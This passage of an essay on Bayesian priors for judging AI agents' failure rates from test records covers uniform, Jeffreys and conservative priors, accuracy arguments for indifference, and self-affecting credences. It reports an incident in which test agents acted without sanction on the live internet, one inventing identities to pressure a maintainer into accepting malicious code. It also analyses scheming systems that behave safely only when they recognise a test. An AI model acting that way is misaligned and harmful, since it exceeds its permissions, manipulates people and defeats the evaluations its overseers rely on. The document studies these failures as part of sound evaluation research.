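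When the evaluator moves from θ to φ, the Fisher information changes by the factor (dθ/dφ)². Taking the square root gives

√I(φ) dφ = √I(θ) dθ

The stretching of the scale and the change in density cancel, so the credence assigned to each set of agents stays the same. Under this rule, the credence that φ exceeds one half is about 95% on either scale.

However, the prior now depends on how the evaluator plans to collect the data. Suppose she sees 2 failures in 40 episodes. If she had planned to stop after 40 episodes, Jeffreys' rule gives a mean failure rate of 6.1%. If she had planned to stop at the second failure, the rule gives a different prior and a mean of 4.9%. Many statisticians think the plan should make no difference, but *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) finds that the probabilities from each prior match long-run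 frequencies much more closely under the plan it was derived for. Either way, a Jeffreys prior is hard to read as a belief about the agent, since the agent's dispositions do not depend on when the evaluator intends to stop.

### One thousand episodes without a failure

After the 1,000 clean episodes, the mean failure rate is 1/1,002 under the uniform prior and 0.5/1,001, or about 1 in 2,000, under the Jeffreys prior. No failures have occurred, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior, which makes the first estimate about twice the second.

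The gap widens for longer forecasts. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next m episodes are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For m = 1,000,000, this is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.1%. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability is close to √[n/(n + m)], or about 3%. A third evaluator who puts half her prior on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly gets 99.9%.

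These forecasts depend on failure rates that the tests can hardly distinguish. An agent that failed on average once in 1,000 episodes would have almost no chance of completing a million without a failure, so almost all of the forecast probability comes from credence in much lower rates. Before the tests, the uniform prior gives a credence of 0.0001% to rates below 1 in a million, the Jeffreys prior 0.06%, and the third evaluator's prior 50%. The clean record raises these figures to about 0.1%, 3.6% and 99.9%. It rules out most rates well above 1 in 1,000, but agents with rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion would both almost certainly have passed. The three priors agree much more closely about the next 100 episodes, giving chances of 91%, 95% and over 99.9% that there will be no failures.

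### Putting half the credence on zero

The third evaluator's prior comes from an old argument about scientific laws. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad showed that under a uniform prior, a general law almost never becomes probable. If all n members sampled from a population of N have some property, the probability that the whole population has it is only (n + 1)/(N + 1). Jeffreys later called this result "preposterous" because it implied that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees bear apples without inspecting nearly all of them. He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the law a fixed share of the prior, however large the population.

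Haldane worked out a version of this for rates in 1932. As Etz and Wagenmakers recount, he gave a prior probability k to a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest over the other rates. If the spread is uniform, n clean trials raise the probability of a zero rate to

(n + 1)k / (nk + 1)

With k = 1/2 and n = 1,000, the evaluator's credence in a zero rate rises to 99.9%. If it had started at only 1 in 1,000, it would still rise to 50%.

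Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, use such priors to study when tests alone can certify a product, prompted by reports blaming software for two Boeing 737 Max accidents. They object to the uniform prior because it gives endless success zero probability after any finite number of successes, which experimenters would find hard to accept. Splitting the extra credence between "always succeeds" and "always fails", a quarter each, gives endless success a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 3) after n successes, or 99.8% in the example. They conclude that the answer depends on the prior, and they favour priors whose results agree with experimenters' intuitions. But an evaluator who chooses a prior because it leads to high confidence can't cite that confidence as a test result.

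The rise to 99.9% also depends on comparing a zero rate with an alternative under which the record is very unlikely. If the agent's rate is not zero, the uniform prior over nonzero rates makes it probably large, so the chance of 1,000 clean episodes is only 1 in 1,001. The record therefore multiplies the odds on a zero rate by 1,001. If the only alternative were a rate of 1 in 100,000, an agent with that rate would have a 99% chance of producing the same record, which would then multiply the odds by only 1.01.

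A credence of one half in a rate of zero needs a justification. It may be reasonable for a short program that engineers have checked line by line. A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so an exact zero is harder to defend unless some barrier outside the model blocks the harmful action. A rate of 1 in a trillion would serve the evaluator just as well for a million episodes, but 1,000 tests cannot justify believing in a rate that low either.

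### Taking the least favourable prior

Software engineers face the same difficulty when they assess protection systems for nuclear power plants. Researchers including Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and Zhao developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs she can support, such as how much credence she gives to failure rates within certain ranges, instead of a complete prior. She then takes every prior consistent with those beliefs, updates each on the evidence, and reports the worst resulting value for the claim at issue.

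*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how Strigini and Povyakalo used the method in 2013 to find the smallest probability that a system's next m runs all succeed after a clean record. Salako and Muhammad derive a general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). In the worst case, the prior puts each range's credence at a single point. They stress that this odd-looking prior is one way of filling in what the assessor left unstated, not a description of what she believes.

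Suppose the evaluator of the AI agent can defend only one belief, a credence of one half that the failure rate is zero. If the other half sits on some rate y, the probability of a clean million after n clean tests, with m = 1,000,000, is

[1 + (1 − y)^(n+m)] / [1 + (1 − y)^n]

The evaluator looks for the failure rate y that minimizes the probability of a clean million episodes. That probability stays high if y is large, because the tests would probably have exposed it, and also if y is tiny, because the agent would probably survive the million episodes. For n = 1,000, the worst value is about 1 in 130,000. An agent with that rate passes all the tests 99% of the time, then almost certainly fails in the next million episodes. The probability of a clean million is then 50.2%, barely above her initial credence of one half.

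The table shows how the probability of a clean million grows with the number of clean test episodes.

| Prior | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 3% | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 99.9% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Half on zero, half least favourable | 50.2% | 52% | 60% | 83% |

The least favourable prior gives a higher probability than the uniform one because the evaluator already assigns a probability of one half to the agent being perfect. Without that belief, or another that favours very low rates, the worst-case probability would be close to zero, so Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as relative. The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. For a claim about only the next 1,000 episodes, the rate that lowers the probability most is about 1 in 1,100.

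They also compare the method with a uniform prior in a case where the two share most of their assumptions. The conservative assessor gives the same credence as the uniform prior to each of three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. But the assessor makes no assumption about how that credence is spread within each range. To reach 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will all succeed, an assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 tests without a failure, while the conservative assessor needs 46,861. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

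A failure is even more damaging when the evaluator has stated only her credence that the failure rate is zero. The failure rules out zero, and nothing she has stated excludes a rate close to 1, so the worst-case probability of future success falls to zero. To avoid this, she needs evidence for another belief, such as that the rate is very probably below some small value even if it isn't zero.

The calculations still treat the tests as independent. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect on conservative results. AI evaluations can be far from independent. If the 1,000 episodes were 50 scenarios, each in 20 versions with different names and dates, and the agent behaved the same way in every version of a scenario, the evaluator would effectively have 50 tests. Under the uniform prior, the mean failure rate would then be 1 in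 52 instead of 1 in 1,002.

### A record with failures: AISI's 122 runs

The prior matters much less once failures have occurred. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw such failures in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

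A uniform prior gives a mean rate of 11/124, or 8.9%, and a Jeffreys prior gives 10.5/123, or 8.5%. Haldane's prior now works too, and gives the observed rate of 8.2%. The estimates are close because adding one or a half to ten failures makes little difference.

But it is unclear what this rate measures, because it pools runs from seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes every unsanctioned action to one or the other, so we can calculate a separate rate for each of them.

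| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Mean rate, uniform prior | Mean rate, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 2.2% | 1.1% |

None of these rates is close to the pooled rate of 8.9%, which depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the pooled rate would probably have been higher, even with the same models. The prior matters again in the bottom row, where there were no failures, and that row still combines five models.

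An evaluator also cannot safely treat the runs of a single model as one series. The calculations with Beta priors rely on what the statistician Bruno de Finetti called exchangeability, which Singpurwalla and Lai explain as the judgement that the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used, so an early failure could make later ones more likely. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits.

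The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI had not anticipated how severe the behaviour would be, whereas the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up. But he wrote this after the event, so it is weak evidence of what a good prior would have been.

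### Systems that behave well only when tested

The analysis so far assumes that θ is the same in tests and in deployment, which is false for a scheming system. If the system recognises every test and copies a safe system's behaviour, it is as likely to pass as a safe one. The likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if the system is scheming divided by its probability if the system is safe, is then 1. Each independent test multiplies the odds of scheming by this ratio, so even a million such tests leave the odds unchanged.

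The earlier evaluator considered four types of system and gave a credence of 0.90 to reliably safe and 0.01 to scheming. A million clean test episodes would practically eliminate the other two types, error-prone and reward-seeking. The remaining two would keep their ratio of 90 to 1, so her credence in scheming would rise from 1% to 1.1%. Expected failures per million episodes would fall from 7 to 0.1 in testing, but only from 127 to 110 in deployment.

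A scheming system may sometimes mistake a test for real deployment, in which case the ratio is no longer exactly 1. Suppose it makes this mistake in one test in a hundred, and fails 1 in 100 of those tests, the same rate as in deployment. Its overall failure rate in tests is then 1 in 10,000. A clean record of 1,000 episodes would multiply the odds of scheming against safety by about 0.9, and one of 10,000 episodes by about 0.37. Making tests harder to recognise increases these mistakes, which can make a clean record far more informative than adding tests the system easily recognises.

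Behaviour in tests may also be worse than in deployment. AISI could not establish to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that attacks people it thinks are imaginary might not attack real people, in which case the test record would overstate the danger. Whether tests overstate or understate the danger depends on what the agent believes and wants, and its behaviour may not be enough to determine that.

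### How far behaviour determines what an agent will do next

This problem doesn't require deception. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that it arises even for a competent, well-informed agent. They assume the agent has an internal model of causes and effects and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. The observer sees the agent's choices and their results, but not the internal model.

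One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure varies. Two internal models fit all the observations perfectly. A second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under the first model, B would help 80% of patients and A would help 20%. Under the second, A would help 80% and B would help 40%. An AI with the first model would choose B and one with the second would choose A, so an observer who doesn't know which model the AI has cannot predict its choice.

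The general result gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action in a new environment. In the medical example, the AI's expected advantage for B over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either action. The range is narrower when the new situation was common in the data. Suppose 90% of the observed patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and that among them B always worked and A never did. The expected advantage of B would then be at least 0.8, and the observer could rule out A.

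Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI knows only that something about the environment has changed, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any action. Hidden goals also widen the range. When the AI pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that this idea counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the medical measure does, the guaranteed minimum for B's advantage drops from −0.4 to −0.64. With no known connection between the two goals, it drops to −1, the lowest possible value.

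These limits apply to what behaviour alone can prove. An observer who knows how developers trained the system may still have good reason to think some internal models, and so some actions, more probable than others. That reason has to enter through the prior, because the remaining models all fit the observed behaviour equally well. Observing the agent in several different environments also narrows the range of possible models, while another thousand episodes in a familiar environment would not.

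## The argument that a uniform prior has the best worst case for accuracy

Evaluators who start from different priors can still disagree widely after a thousand clean episodes, so a general reason to prefer one prior would be useful. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, offers a reason to prefer the uniform prior in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*. He argues that people who depart from it without evidence "risk greater inaccuracy than they need to", but he does not claim that the possibilities are equally likely.

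### The premises

*Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew, 2018) builds the argument from an account of what makes credences good, a rule for choosing between options, and a theorem that connects the two.

On Pettigrew's account, accuracy is the only thing that makes a credence good from a purely epistemic point of view, meaning for someone who cares about the truth and not about practical results. The ideal is a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and credences are better the closer they come to it. Pettigrew lists the properties that a good measure of closeness should have and shows that only squared distance has them all, so he measures inaccuracy with the Brier score.

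The argument uses the worst-case rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. In a blog post, *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), Pettigrew explains why someone who has no evidence and has not yet formed any credences cannot choose the prior with the best expected accuracy instead. Calculating an expectation requires probabilities, which this person does not have. Borrowing them from some prior would not help, because under a strictly proper score every prior assigns the highest expected accuracy to itself. Pettigrew adds that a researcher who has to pick priors for a statistical model is often in much the same position.

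Pettigrew defends other norms using the same account of accuracy but weaker rules of choice. For example, he derives the probability axioms from the rule that one should never choose an option if another is better however things turn out. That rule gives no reason to prefer the uniform prior to other coherent priors, because each of them is more accurate than the uniform one in at least one possibility. The argument for indifference therefore needs the much stronger worst-case rule, and Pettigrew puts it forward "with more hesitation" than the others.

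### The proof

Suppose exactly one of n possibilities is true, and a prior gives them credences p₁ to pₙ, which sum to 1. If possibility k is true, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all n:

(1 − pₖ)² + (the sum of pᵢ² over the other possibilities) = 1 − 2pₖ + Σpᵢ²

Under the uniform prior every credence is 1/n, so the score is 1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n, whichever possibility is true.

Under any other prior, the lowest credence, m, is below 1/n. The sum of squares Σpᵢ² is greater than 1/n, because it equals 1/n + Σ(pᵢ − 1/n)², and the second term is positive unless all the credences are equal. If the possibility with credence m is true, the score is therefore 1 − 2m + Σpᵢ² > 1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n. Every other prior thus has a worse worst case than the uniform prior.

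The table applies this to the four types of system from earlier and lists each prior's credences in this order: reliably safe, error-prone, reward-seeking and scheming. The last column is also each prior's worst case.

| Prior | Score if the system is reliably safe | Score if the system is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.32 |
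| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.80 |

The last row shows the prior of the evaluator who thought scheming improbable. Its score is almost the best possible if she is right about the system and almost 2, the worst possible, if the system is a schemer.

The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, recalls that his argument assumes only two properties of an inaccuracy measure. The measure must be "egalitarian", meaning that relabelling the possibilities makes no difference, and it must make indifference "immodest", meaning that no other prior is at least as accurate as the uniform one in every possibility. The second property implies that any other prior is less accurate than the uniform prior in at least one possibility. The first implies that the uniform prior has the same score in every possibility, so the other prior's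 worst score is worse than the uniform prior's. For example, under the logarithmic score, the uniform prior gets 1.39 whichever of the four types the system is, while (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gets 2.30 in its worst case.

The theorem takes the list of possibilities as given, so it does not solve the problem of partition dependence. An evaluator who divides "unsafe" into more possibilities still ends up with a lower credence in S.

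### Williamson's practical version

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that also covers people who have some evidence. He supposes that the evidence limits the objective chances to a range. Each credence has an expected loss under each chance in that range, and he recommends the credence whose highest expected loss is lowest.

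"Loss" here means practical cost. The person does not yet know which decisions she will face, so she needs a general estimate of how costly it is to have a given credence in something that turns out to be true. Williamson makes four assumptions about this cost:

- Full belief in a truth costs nothing.
- The cost rises as the credence in the truth falls.
- The cost for one proposition depends only on the credence in that proposition.
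- Costs add up across independent matters.

Together, these assumptions imply that the loss is −k log x, where x is the credence in the truth and k is a positive constant. The logarithm comes largely from the fourth assumption. If someone has credences of 0.5 and 0.2 in two independent truths, her credence that both are true is 0.1, and the logarithm is the function that turns this multiplication into addition.

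Suppose a developer's evidence shows only that the chance of S lies between 0.4 and 0.9. A credence of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 whatever the chance is (with k = 1 and natural logarithms). The midpoint, 0.65, has a higher worst-case expected loss of 0.80, which occurs if the chance is 0.4. Williamson therefore recommends 0.5, even though most of the range is above 0.5. He defends equal credences whenever the evidence allows them, whereas Pettigrew's argument covers only the case of no evidence. If the developer instead knew that the chance was at least 0.8, the best choice would be 0.8, the permitted value closest to 0.5. In general, the recommended distribution is the permitted one with the highest value of a generalised form of entropy, so this argument also supports maximum-entropy priors.

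Williamson assumes that a person has a finite list of the most specific possibilities she can express, and asks her to spread her belief evenly over it. This settles which list to use but makes the prior depend on her vocabulary. An evaluator who learned to distinguish 97 goals a schemer might have would have to raise her credence in scheming as a result.

The same mathematics works whether "loss" means inaccuracy or bad practical consequences, so Williamson asks which reading is better. He prefers the practical one because of Evidentialism, the view that beliefs are epistemically rational if and only if they are compatible with the evidence. When there is no evidence, every credence in S meets this condition, including 0 and 1. Requiring a credence of 1/2 therefore goes beyond the evidence, and only a practical reason could justify it.

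He illustrates the distinction with a cancer patient who knows she has a 0.7 chance of having a genetic profile and that people with this profile have a 0.8 chance of survival. Her overall chance is therefore between 0.56 and 0.86, depending on the survival rate of people without the profile. If confidence itself improves survival, she has a good reason to be as confident as the evidence allows. But that reason comes from wanting to live and is not evidence that the higher figure is correct.

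Pettigrew defends the epistemic reading by arguing that accuracy explains more than Evidentialism does, because the single goal of accuracy accounts both for fitting beliefs to the evidence and for gathering more of it. Williamson replies that accuracy explains too much, since it also yields norms, such as indifference, that look practical. He seems to be right about this. Caring about accuracy does not by itself require concentrating on the worst case, and an aversion to bad results is an attitude to risk rather than something the evidence supports.

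The practical reading has its own weakness when the subject is an AI system. Williamson's assumptions describe someone who doesn't know what she will use her credence for, but an evaluator usually knows she will use it to decide whether to release the system. She can estimate the losses from that decision directly, and they may not be logarithmic.

### Why the worst case should govern

In *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017), Sophie Horowitz examines how much Pettigrew's results depend on his decision rules and questions whether the worst-case rule can justify indifference. In the 1970s, John Rawls argued for the same rule in political philosophy, while the economist John Harsanyi denied that it could serve as a basis for morality.

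Pettigrew himself illustrates how extreme the rule is with a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and loses £1 if it does not. Someone who follows the worst-case rule turns it down, because losing £1 is worse than losing nothing. The example is a little unfair to the argument, which applies the rule only where there is no evidence, and there is a great deal of evidence about sunrises. But the rule also ignores gains when it is used to choose a prior. Moving from the uniform prior to (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) improves the score by 0.27 if the system is safe and worsens it by 0.13 otherwise. Someone who follows the rule would reject this move because of the possible 0.13 loss, however large the possible gain.

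A less extreme rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, which is the difference between the result one gets and the best result one could have had. Refusing the sunrise bet risks a regret of £1 billion and accepting it risks only £1, so this rule favours accepting. The rule still favours the uniform prior, because some prior would have scored a perfect 0 whatever the truth is, and so the regret for any prior equals its Brier score. An objector therefore has to do more than point out that the worst-case rule gives foolish advice about bets.

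The more serious difficulty is that other attitudes to risk also seem reasonable. The Hurwicz criterion, which Pettigrew also discusses, takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst results. Suppose an evaluator gives the best result a weight of w and has a credence x in S of at least 1/2. The average of her Brier scores for S is then

w(1 − x)² + (1 − w)x²

This is lowest at x = w if w is more than 1/2, and at x = 1/2 if w is less. A cautious evaluator therefore still chooses 1/2. An evaluator with w = 0.7 can choose either 0.7 or 0.3, because the criterion gives the same score to a credence in S as to an equal credence in its negation.

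The idea of accuracy does not determine w. In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Babic contrasts Thomas Jefferson, who thought ignorance was better than error, with the psychologist and philosopher William James, who thought such nervousness about error was excessive. Both valued truth, but they disagreed about how much error to risk for it.

Pettigrew has since described another rule, crediting a suggestion by Horowitz, in *The initial point of view*, a 2025 lecture handout for the University of Oxford. Roughly, an option is permissible if no other option is sure to beat it and its result is certain to meet some minimum standard and might meet a higher one. Suppose an evaluator insists on a Brier score for S no worse than 0.49 and wants a possible score of 0.16 or better. Credences from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7 meet both standards. A credence of 0.5, which the worst-case rule required,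 is certain to score 0.25, so it fails the second standard and is not permissible.

### A prior that cannot learn

Wayne Myrvold argues in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) that the credences Pettigrew recommends make it impossible to learn from experience, and that this is a reason to reject the extreme caution behind them.

Suppose an evaluator will watch an AI agent for 11 episodes, each of which is either safe or a failure. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible sequences, and the uniform prior assigns each a credence of 1/2,048. If the first ten episodes are safe, only two sequences remain possible, one in which the eleventh episode is safe and one in which it is a failure. These two still have equal credence, so the evaluator's credence that the eleventh episode will be safe is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the first ten episodes had all been failures. In a longer sequence, the credence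 that the next episode will be safe would still be 1/2 after a million safe episodes.

Suppose instead that she spreads her belief evenly over failure rates. Each possible number of failures, from 0 to 11, then has a credence of 1/12. Only one sequence has no failures, so it gets the full 1/12. A single failure could fall in any of 11 places, so the sequence in which only the last episode fails has a credence of 1/132. After ten safe episodes, only these two sequences remain possible, and the odds are 11 to 1 that the next episode will be safe. That is a credence of 11/12, which agrees with Laplace's rule.

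The prior that allows learning has a slightly worse worst case than the uniform prior. The uniform prior scores 0.9995 on each of the 2,048 sequences, while the other prior's worst score is about 1.015, when the agent fails in five or six of the 11 episodes. The difference is less than 1% of the maximum score of 2. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would give up all learning from the tests to avoid this difference.

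Applying Pettigrew's argument to failure rates instead of sequences does not rescue it. Sequences are the more finely divided possibilities, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the coarser description except that it leads to better learning. That reason depends on beliefs about how evidence works, so it cannot be part of a case for starting without such beliefs.

Williamson's version could avoid the problem in a different way, by letting evidence about chances restrict credences directly. If ten safe episodes showed that the chance of a safe episode was at least 0.8, the credence would also have to be at least 0.8. But the evaluator would need a rule for turning a test record into a range of chances, and all the learning would come from that rule.

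The Hurwicz criterion helps only a little. Myrvold finds that it allows some learning, though not of the sort one would expect. For example, with a weight of 0.2 on the best case, the best prior by this criterion puts a credence of 0.2 on one sequence and spreads the rest evenly over the other 2,047. If the favoured sequence is the one with no failures, ten safe episodes raise the evaluator's credence that the eleventh will be safe to 99.8%. But if the first episode is a failure and the next nine are safe, the favoured sequence is ruled out and her credence is only 1/2. The criterion would also have allowed her to favour any other sequence, including one with failures scattered at random.

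Wolfgang Schwarz has found that the choice of score matters in a similar way. A cubic score pushes a person towards the uniform prior, which gives sceptical hypotheses as much weight as any others, while the absolute distance between credence and truth pushes them towards a prior that rules out sceptical hypotheses completely. A reasonable evaluator wants a prior between the two, so that she expects a well-tested agent to go on behaving as it has but can discover if it doesn't.

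### When some errors matter more than others

Babic accepts the idea of limiting epistemic risk, but denies that this always leads to a uniform prior. He calls a credence risk-free if its inaccuracy is the same whether the proposition is true or false. The risk-free credence is 1/2 under the Brier score, which treats errors in both directions alike, but not under a score that treats them differently.

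An earlier example showed that simply multiplying the penalty for one kind of error makes the Brier score improper. Proper scores can be asymmetric, though. Consider this one, where x is the credence in S:

- loss if S is true: (1 − x)³/3
- loss if S is false: x²/2 − x³/3

This score is one third of the one that Babic takes from the philosopher James Joyce, and dividing by three does not affect any comparison. If someone's credence in S is c and she reports x, the slope of her expected loss with respect to x is (1 − x)(x − c). This is negative when x is below c and positive when x is above it, so her expected loss is lowest at x = c, which makes the score proper.

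The first loss falls as x rises and the second grows, so the worst-case loss is smallest where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives x²/2 − x + 1/3 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 1 − √(1/3), or about 0.42. At that credence, the loss is 0.064 whether S is true or false. At a credence of 1/2, the loss is 0.083 if S is false, so the even split no longer has the best worst case.

Surprisingly, the worst-case credence in S has gone down, even though this score gives a larger penalty for complete disbelief in a safe system (0.333) than for complete trust in a dangerous one (0.167). An evaluator who thinks misplaced trust is worse might use the mirror image of the score, with the two penalties exchanged, and she would arrive at a credence in S of 0.58. For her, lowering the credence from 1 to 1/2 reduces the penalty for trusting a dangerous system from 0.333 to 0.042. At 1/2, her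 penalty would be larger if the system were safe (0.083), so she has to raise her credence a little to balance the two. A worst-case credence is therefore not a cautious credence in the ordinary sense, and nobody should read it as advice about whether to release a system.

Pettigrew can reply that accuracy is closeness to the truth, that squared distance is the only measure with the properties he lists, and that the consequences of mistakes should affect decisions, not the measure of accuracy. This position is reasonable and fits the usual practice of reporting an honest credence and setting a strict standard for release. Babic thinks that people may have practical reasons for valuing accuracy in a particular way. A weather forecaster may care more about failing to predict a tornado than about raising a false alarm. Even someone who sides with Pettigrew has to concede part of Babic's point,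 since the uniform prior follows only if errors in every direction count equally. Babic likewise observes that defenders of maximum entropy commit themselves both to minimizing epistemic risk and to treating all errors alike.

### Pettigrew's revision of 2022

Pettigrew has since given up the claim that rationality requires the uniform prior. In his book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), he argues that rationality permits many attitudes to epistemic risk and that different attitudes lead to different priors. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can permit more than one rational response. He developed this view in blog posts, including *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020), which contrasts it with the view that each body of evidence permits only one.

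The new argument relies on a generalised Hurwicz criterion. A person ranks all the possible results from best to worst and gives each position in the ranking a weight, rather than weighting only the best and worst results. According to Babic's (2025) review of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, risk-averse or risk-neutral weights lead to the uniform prior, and for any prior, some weights permit it.

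Under the Brier score, for example, if the weights decrease from the best result to the worst, the best prior has credences equal to the weights. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 lead to a credence of 0.7 in one of the four types of system and 0.1 in each of the others. The weights do not determine which type gets the 0.7, so the same attitude to risk permits a credence of 0.7 either that the system is safe or that it is scheming.

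The revision changes Pettigrew's answer to Myrvold. In *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, a chapter of the book, Pettigrew (2022) concludes that priors which rule out learning must be permissible, however unwelcome the results, but that nobody is required to adopt them. This removes the most damaging part of the objection. It also means that an evaluator can watch an agent complete a million safe episodes, keep her credence that the next will be safe at 1/2, and have made no mistake in her reasoning, which many people will find hard to accept.

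Another doubt in Babic's review is that a person can reach a high credence in a wild conspiracy theory by starting with a high enough prior. Pettigrew answers that there may be practical objections to acting on such a belief, but Babic wanted more discussion of the belief itself. The same question arises about a developer who starts out almost certain that its product is safe. Under the revised view, that near-certainty could be perfectly rational, so a regulator would need another reason to ignore it.

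Another worry is that permissivism lets people change their priors whenever they like. In the first example, the evaluator's credence in an agent's safety fell from 0.8 to 0.21 when the agent failed a simulation. If she could go back and start from 0.984 instead, the same failure would leave her at 0.8. Pettigrew answers that changing credences without new evidence counts as an update, and a bad one, because it violates conditionalization. But if she no longer regards her old credences as authoritative, she is starting afresh, which he considers neither rational nor irrational. Babic finds it hard to tell these two cases apart. In practice, an institution can address the worry by writing down its prior before testing begins.

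Babic also doubts that people can choose their beliefs, and so doubts that a rule for choosing them can guide anyone. He would use epistemic risk only to assess credences people already have. This doubt has less force for AI evaluation, where someone has to enter a number into a risk calculation.

The original argument still supports spreading belief evenly over a list of possibilities, but only for an evaluator who has no relevant evidence, accepts that list, treats all errors alike and wants above all to avoid the worst score. Few evaluators of AI systems meet the first condition, since they usually know something about how developers trained the system and how similar systems have behaved.

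### Truth that does not depend on the credence

The proof also assumes that the choice of prior does not affect the truth about the system. This premise is easy to overlook because it holds in most ordinary cases. In the table of scores for the four types, each row is a prior and each column is a possible truth about the system. The worst case in each row is meaningful only if the choice of row does not affect which column applies. An outside evaluator who keeps her credence to herself can usually rely on this. Williamson's cancer patient cannot, because her chance of survival depends partly on how confident she is. Neither can an AI system whose credence in its own safety affects how it behaves.

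## When a system's credence about itself affects whether it is true

The response function f gives the chance f(x) that S is true if the system holds credence x in S. If the credence makes no difference to whether S is true, f has the same value for every x. A credence x is self-consistent if f(x) = x, meaning that the chance of S is x when the system's credence is x. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f.

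The calculations below assume that the credence a system states is also the one that guides its conduct.

### Leap, Promotion and Arrogance

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes several people whose credence in a claim affects whether that claim is true. Three of her cases also apply to AI systems, though the AI versions here are invented.

In Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. Whatever credence x he has in succeeding, his chance of success is also x. The response function is f(x) = x, so every credence is self-consistent. An AI agent moving a hospital's records to a new server might be in a similar position. If it expects to finish without doing damage, it follows the procedure to the end. If it expects to fail, it abandons the procedure halfway and improvises, and records get lost.

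In Promotion, an employee has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If the employee's credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so the only self-consistent credence is 1/2. A corresponding AI agent asks a person to confirm every risky step while it doubts its own safety, but stops asking once it feels sure that it is safe.

In Arrogance, a man wonders whether he is arrogant. If his credence is low, that is evidence that he is arrogant, because arrogant people seldom suspect it of themselves. But the low credence doesn't make him arrogant, so raising it would not make him humble. Similarly, the same training that makes an AI system careless might also lead it to overrate its own safety.

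Suppose a developer has 200 models. Half of them have a credence of 0.9 in their own safety, and 60 of these 100 are safe. The other half have a credence of 0.6, and 85 of them are safe. Someone who knows only a model's credence should therefore trust a less confident model more. If the developer now retrains the first hundred to have a credence of 0.6 and changes nothing else, 60 of them will still be safe. A credence of 0.6 will then indicate a 72.5% chance of safety instead of 85%, because the retraining has mixed the two groups.

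Evidential decision theory evaluates an act partly by what it indicates about the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* explains that the two theories agree about a case like Leap, where the credence helps cause the outcome as well as indicating it, but can disagree about a case like Arrogance. A developer choosing a system's credence should use the causal reading of f, because retraining can destroy a correlation that held before. An outside evaluator who only observes the credence can use the evidential reading.

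### Recalculating the worst case

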